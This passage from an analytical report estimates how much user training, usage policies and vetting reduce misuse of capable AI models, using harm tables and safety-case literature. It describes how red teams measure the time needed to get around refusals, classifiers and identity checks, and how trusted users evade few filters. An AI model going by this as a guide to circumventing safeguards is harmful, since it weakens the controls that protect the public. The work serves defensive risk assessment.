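| Malicious | 2 | 0% | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 152 | 14% | 130 | | 1,200 | 1,168 |

Every number in the calculation rests on an assumption:

- The breach counts of 100, 50 and 2 are invented.
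- The 12% comes from the San Diego phishing trial. Using it assumes that careless AI use responds to training as clicking on phishing emails does.
- The 20% comes from ICML. Using it assumes that a policy, compared with no policy, has the same effect as a ban compared with limited permission.
- The 0% for malicious misuse is an assumption, not a measurement.
- The harm weights are invented. They make one malicious breach as harmful as 500 careless ones.
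- Harms simply add up, and the safeguards do not change how harmful the remaining breaches are.

The closest evidence for the 0% comes from trials of warnings shown to intruders. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime programmes, rates these warnings "Ineffective" based on three randomised trials. In one trial, which used 660 decoys, the warning banner did not significantly reduce either repeat visits or the share of intruders who typed commands on their first visit. But the trials included only people who had already broken in, so they could not measure how many others a rule or a threat had discouraged. The true figure for malicious misuse could therefore be above zero.

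On these assumptions, the safeguards reduce the number of breaches by about 14% but expected harm by less than 3%. This is because they do not affect malicious users, who commit about one in 76 breaches but cause five-sixths of the harm. Even a perfect course and policy that prevented every careless and knowing breach would reduce the harm by only 17%. An organisation that judged its safeguards by counting breaches would overestimate their effect on harm more than fivefold.

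The organisation should grant access if the benefit is greater than the expected harm, measured in the same units. The course and policy can change that decision only if the benefit is between 1,168 and 1,200, where access is worth granting with the safeguards but not without them.

The course and the policy may still be worth having for the careless breaches they prevent. If each breach costs $1,000, the course saves $12,000 a year and the policy saves $20,000. An hour of training for 1,000 people whose time costs $50 an hour would cost $50,000, so the course would lose money. The policy might pay for itself, depending on how much it costs to enforce.

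### Which assumptions change the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harm before | Harm after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1,200 | 1,168 | 2.7% |
| The course increases careless breaches by 16% | 1,200 | 1,196 | 0.3% |
| The course and policy are twice as effective | 1,200 | 1,136 | 5.3% |
| A malicious breach has a weight of 5 | 210 | 178 | 15.2% |
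| A malicious breach has a weight of 50 | 300 | 268 | 10.7% |
| A malicious breach has a weight of 5,000 | 10,200 | 10,168 | 0.3% |
| The safeguards prevent 10% of malicious breaches | 1,200 | 1,068 | 11.0% |
| Monitoring finds half of malicious breaches in time to halve their harm | 1,200 | 918 | 23.5% |

Better measurements of the effect of training would hardly change the decision. The evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, and another at a US university, in which employees who had completed training were more likely to click on a phishing email. Neither was a proper randomised trial. But even if the true effect of the course were as bad as in the 15-month phishing trial, or twice as good as in San Diego, careless misuse would remain a small part of the harm.

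The weight given to a malicious breach matters far more. The insurer's unfiltered system could help a claims handler write threats, which would be serious for the victim but far less damaging than an attack on a hospital's computers. With a weight of 5 or 50, the course and policy would reduce expected harm by 11% to 15%. For a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, a weight of 5,000 might be too low, and the course and policy would make almost no difference to expected harm at that weight or higher.

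The estimated benefit is also sensitive to small changes in the share of malicious breaches prevented. Preventing 3.2% of them, or about one every 16 years, would reduce harm as much as the course and policy do by preventing careless and knowing breaches. No study of these measures is precise enough to distinguish a 3% reduction from zero. The organisation therefore cannot rule out that its policy reduces malicious breaches, but it has no evidence to justify relying on that benefit.

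The detection rate affects the estimate because it determines how accurately the organisation knows its starting numbers. If it had taken the figures of 100, 50 and 2 from its own logs, and the logs had recorded half of the careless and knowing breaches but only a tenth of the malicious ones, the true numbers would be 200, 100 and 20. Expected harm would then be 10,400, and the course and policy would reduce it by 0.6%. If the logs had recorded the same share of every kind, the percentage reduction would not change.

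Detection can also stop a breach before it does all its damage. The last row of the table assumes that monitoring finds half of the malicious breaches and prevents half of the harm from each one it finds. That would prevent 250 units of harm, nearly eight times as much as the course and policy. The benefit disappears if the damage is complete before anyone reads the alert, which might happen when a user needs only one answer.

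### Would the effects be similar for AI access?

None of the measured cases involved a small group of vetted people using a powerful AI system. The figures of 12% and 20% may be too low for such a group, because its members have more to lose and are easier to watch. If access is worth $20,000 a year to a security tester who sees a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one breach is $2,000, far more than the two hours of work an ICML reviewer could expect to lose. A manager with 75 approved users can also explain the rules to each in person, which nobody could do for ICML's 17,886 reviewers.

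However, vetting does not guarantee that users will behave well. Financial advisers and representatives have to pass exams, yet Sutherland found that about 8% of them have misconduct on their records, some of it minor. Vetting may also reduce how much a promise adds. If it removes the careless applicants and the opportunists, the remaining offenders may be those best at hiding their intentions.

There are stronger reasons to think the figures are too high, at least for serious misuse. The oath study offered people pennies for lying, while a stolen database or a working attack could be worth far more. People may also be less honest when they can leave the dishonest act to a machine. Determined users will try to avoid detection, and some misuse will come from outsiders who have signed nothing, like the people in the forum who used Claude Mythos Preview.

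An organisation is unlikely to be able to tell from its own experience whether its course and policy reduce misuse. At the rate in the example, a group of 75 users would commit about 11 breaches a year, but a malicious one only about every seven years. Several years without a malicious breach would be normal even if the course and policy had no effect. A planner could reasonably try reductions of 10% to 30% for careless and knowing misuse and check whether the access decision changes, but it is safer to assume no reduction in malicious misuse until someone measures one.

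### How safety cases treat vetting and policies

AI developers and researchers have begun to set out arguments of this kind as safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to do serious harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has those skills and argues that specific mitigations keep the risk tolerably low. An organisation that offers a capable, lightly restricted model cannot make an inability case, and it has removed some of the mitigations that a control case normally relies on.

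The most detailed public example gives user-side safeguards no credit at all. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe an imaginary developer that relies on the following:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests
- classifiers that block suspicious requests and answers
- identity checks
- account bans and reports to the police
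- cash rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards
- rapid repair of the weaknesses they find

User training, usage policies and signed promises are not on the list.

Clymer and colleagues measure these safeguards by how much time they cost a would-be attacker. In their model, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts to cause large-scale harm, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The risk that the AI system adds is this result minus the result of the same calculation for a world without the system.

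Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 harmful questions and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days for the same chance of success, and many attackers will give up first. The developer estimates the extra time by paying a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and recording how long the team takes to get each answer.

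Identity checks affect the estimate only through the delay they add after a ban. The developer tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores, because banning their accounts would interrupt the test. To set the size of the penalty, a separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

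A signed promise would score almost nothing in such a test, because the red team can tick a box in a second and the developer pays them to break the rules. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it can't represent a person who reads the policy and decides not to try. This is a cautious choice more than a finding that policies are useless, since the true risk would be lower than the estimate if a policy did deter some attackers. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs.

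The example covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It does not cover careless or knowing misuse, or the experts who join trusted access programmes. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer dangerous capabilities to verified users, such as virologists at universities, and ban those who break the terms of service. They do not estimate how many verified users would break those terms.

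An approved user has few filters to evade, so the safeguards add almost no time and the chance of success is about the same as without them. A safety case for trusted access would therefore have to rest mainly on showing that few malicious people get approved and that monitoring stops them quickly. The developer could test its vetting much as it would test the identity checks, by paying a red team to apply with false employers and invented projects and counting how many get in. If vetting excluded half of the malicious users in the estimate for 1,000 people, expected harm would fall from 1,168 to 668, a reduction more than 15 times that from the course and policy combined.
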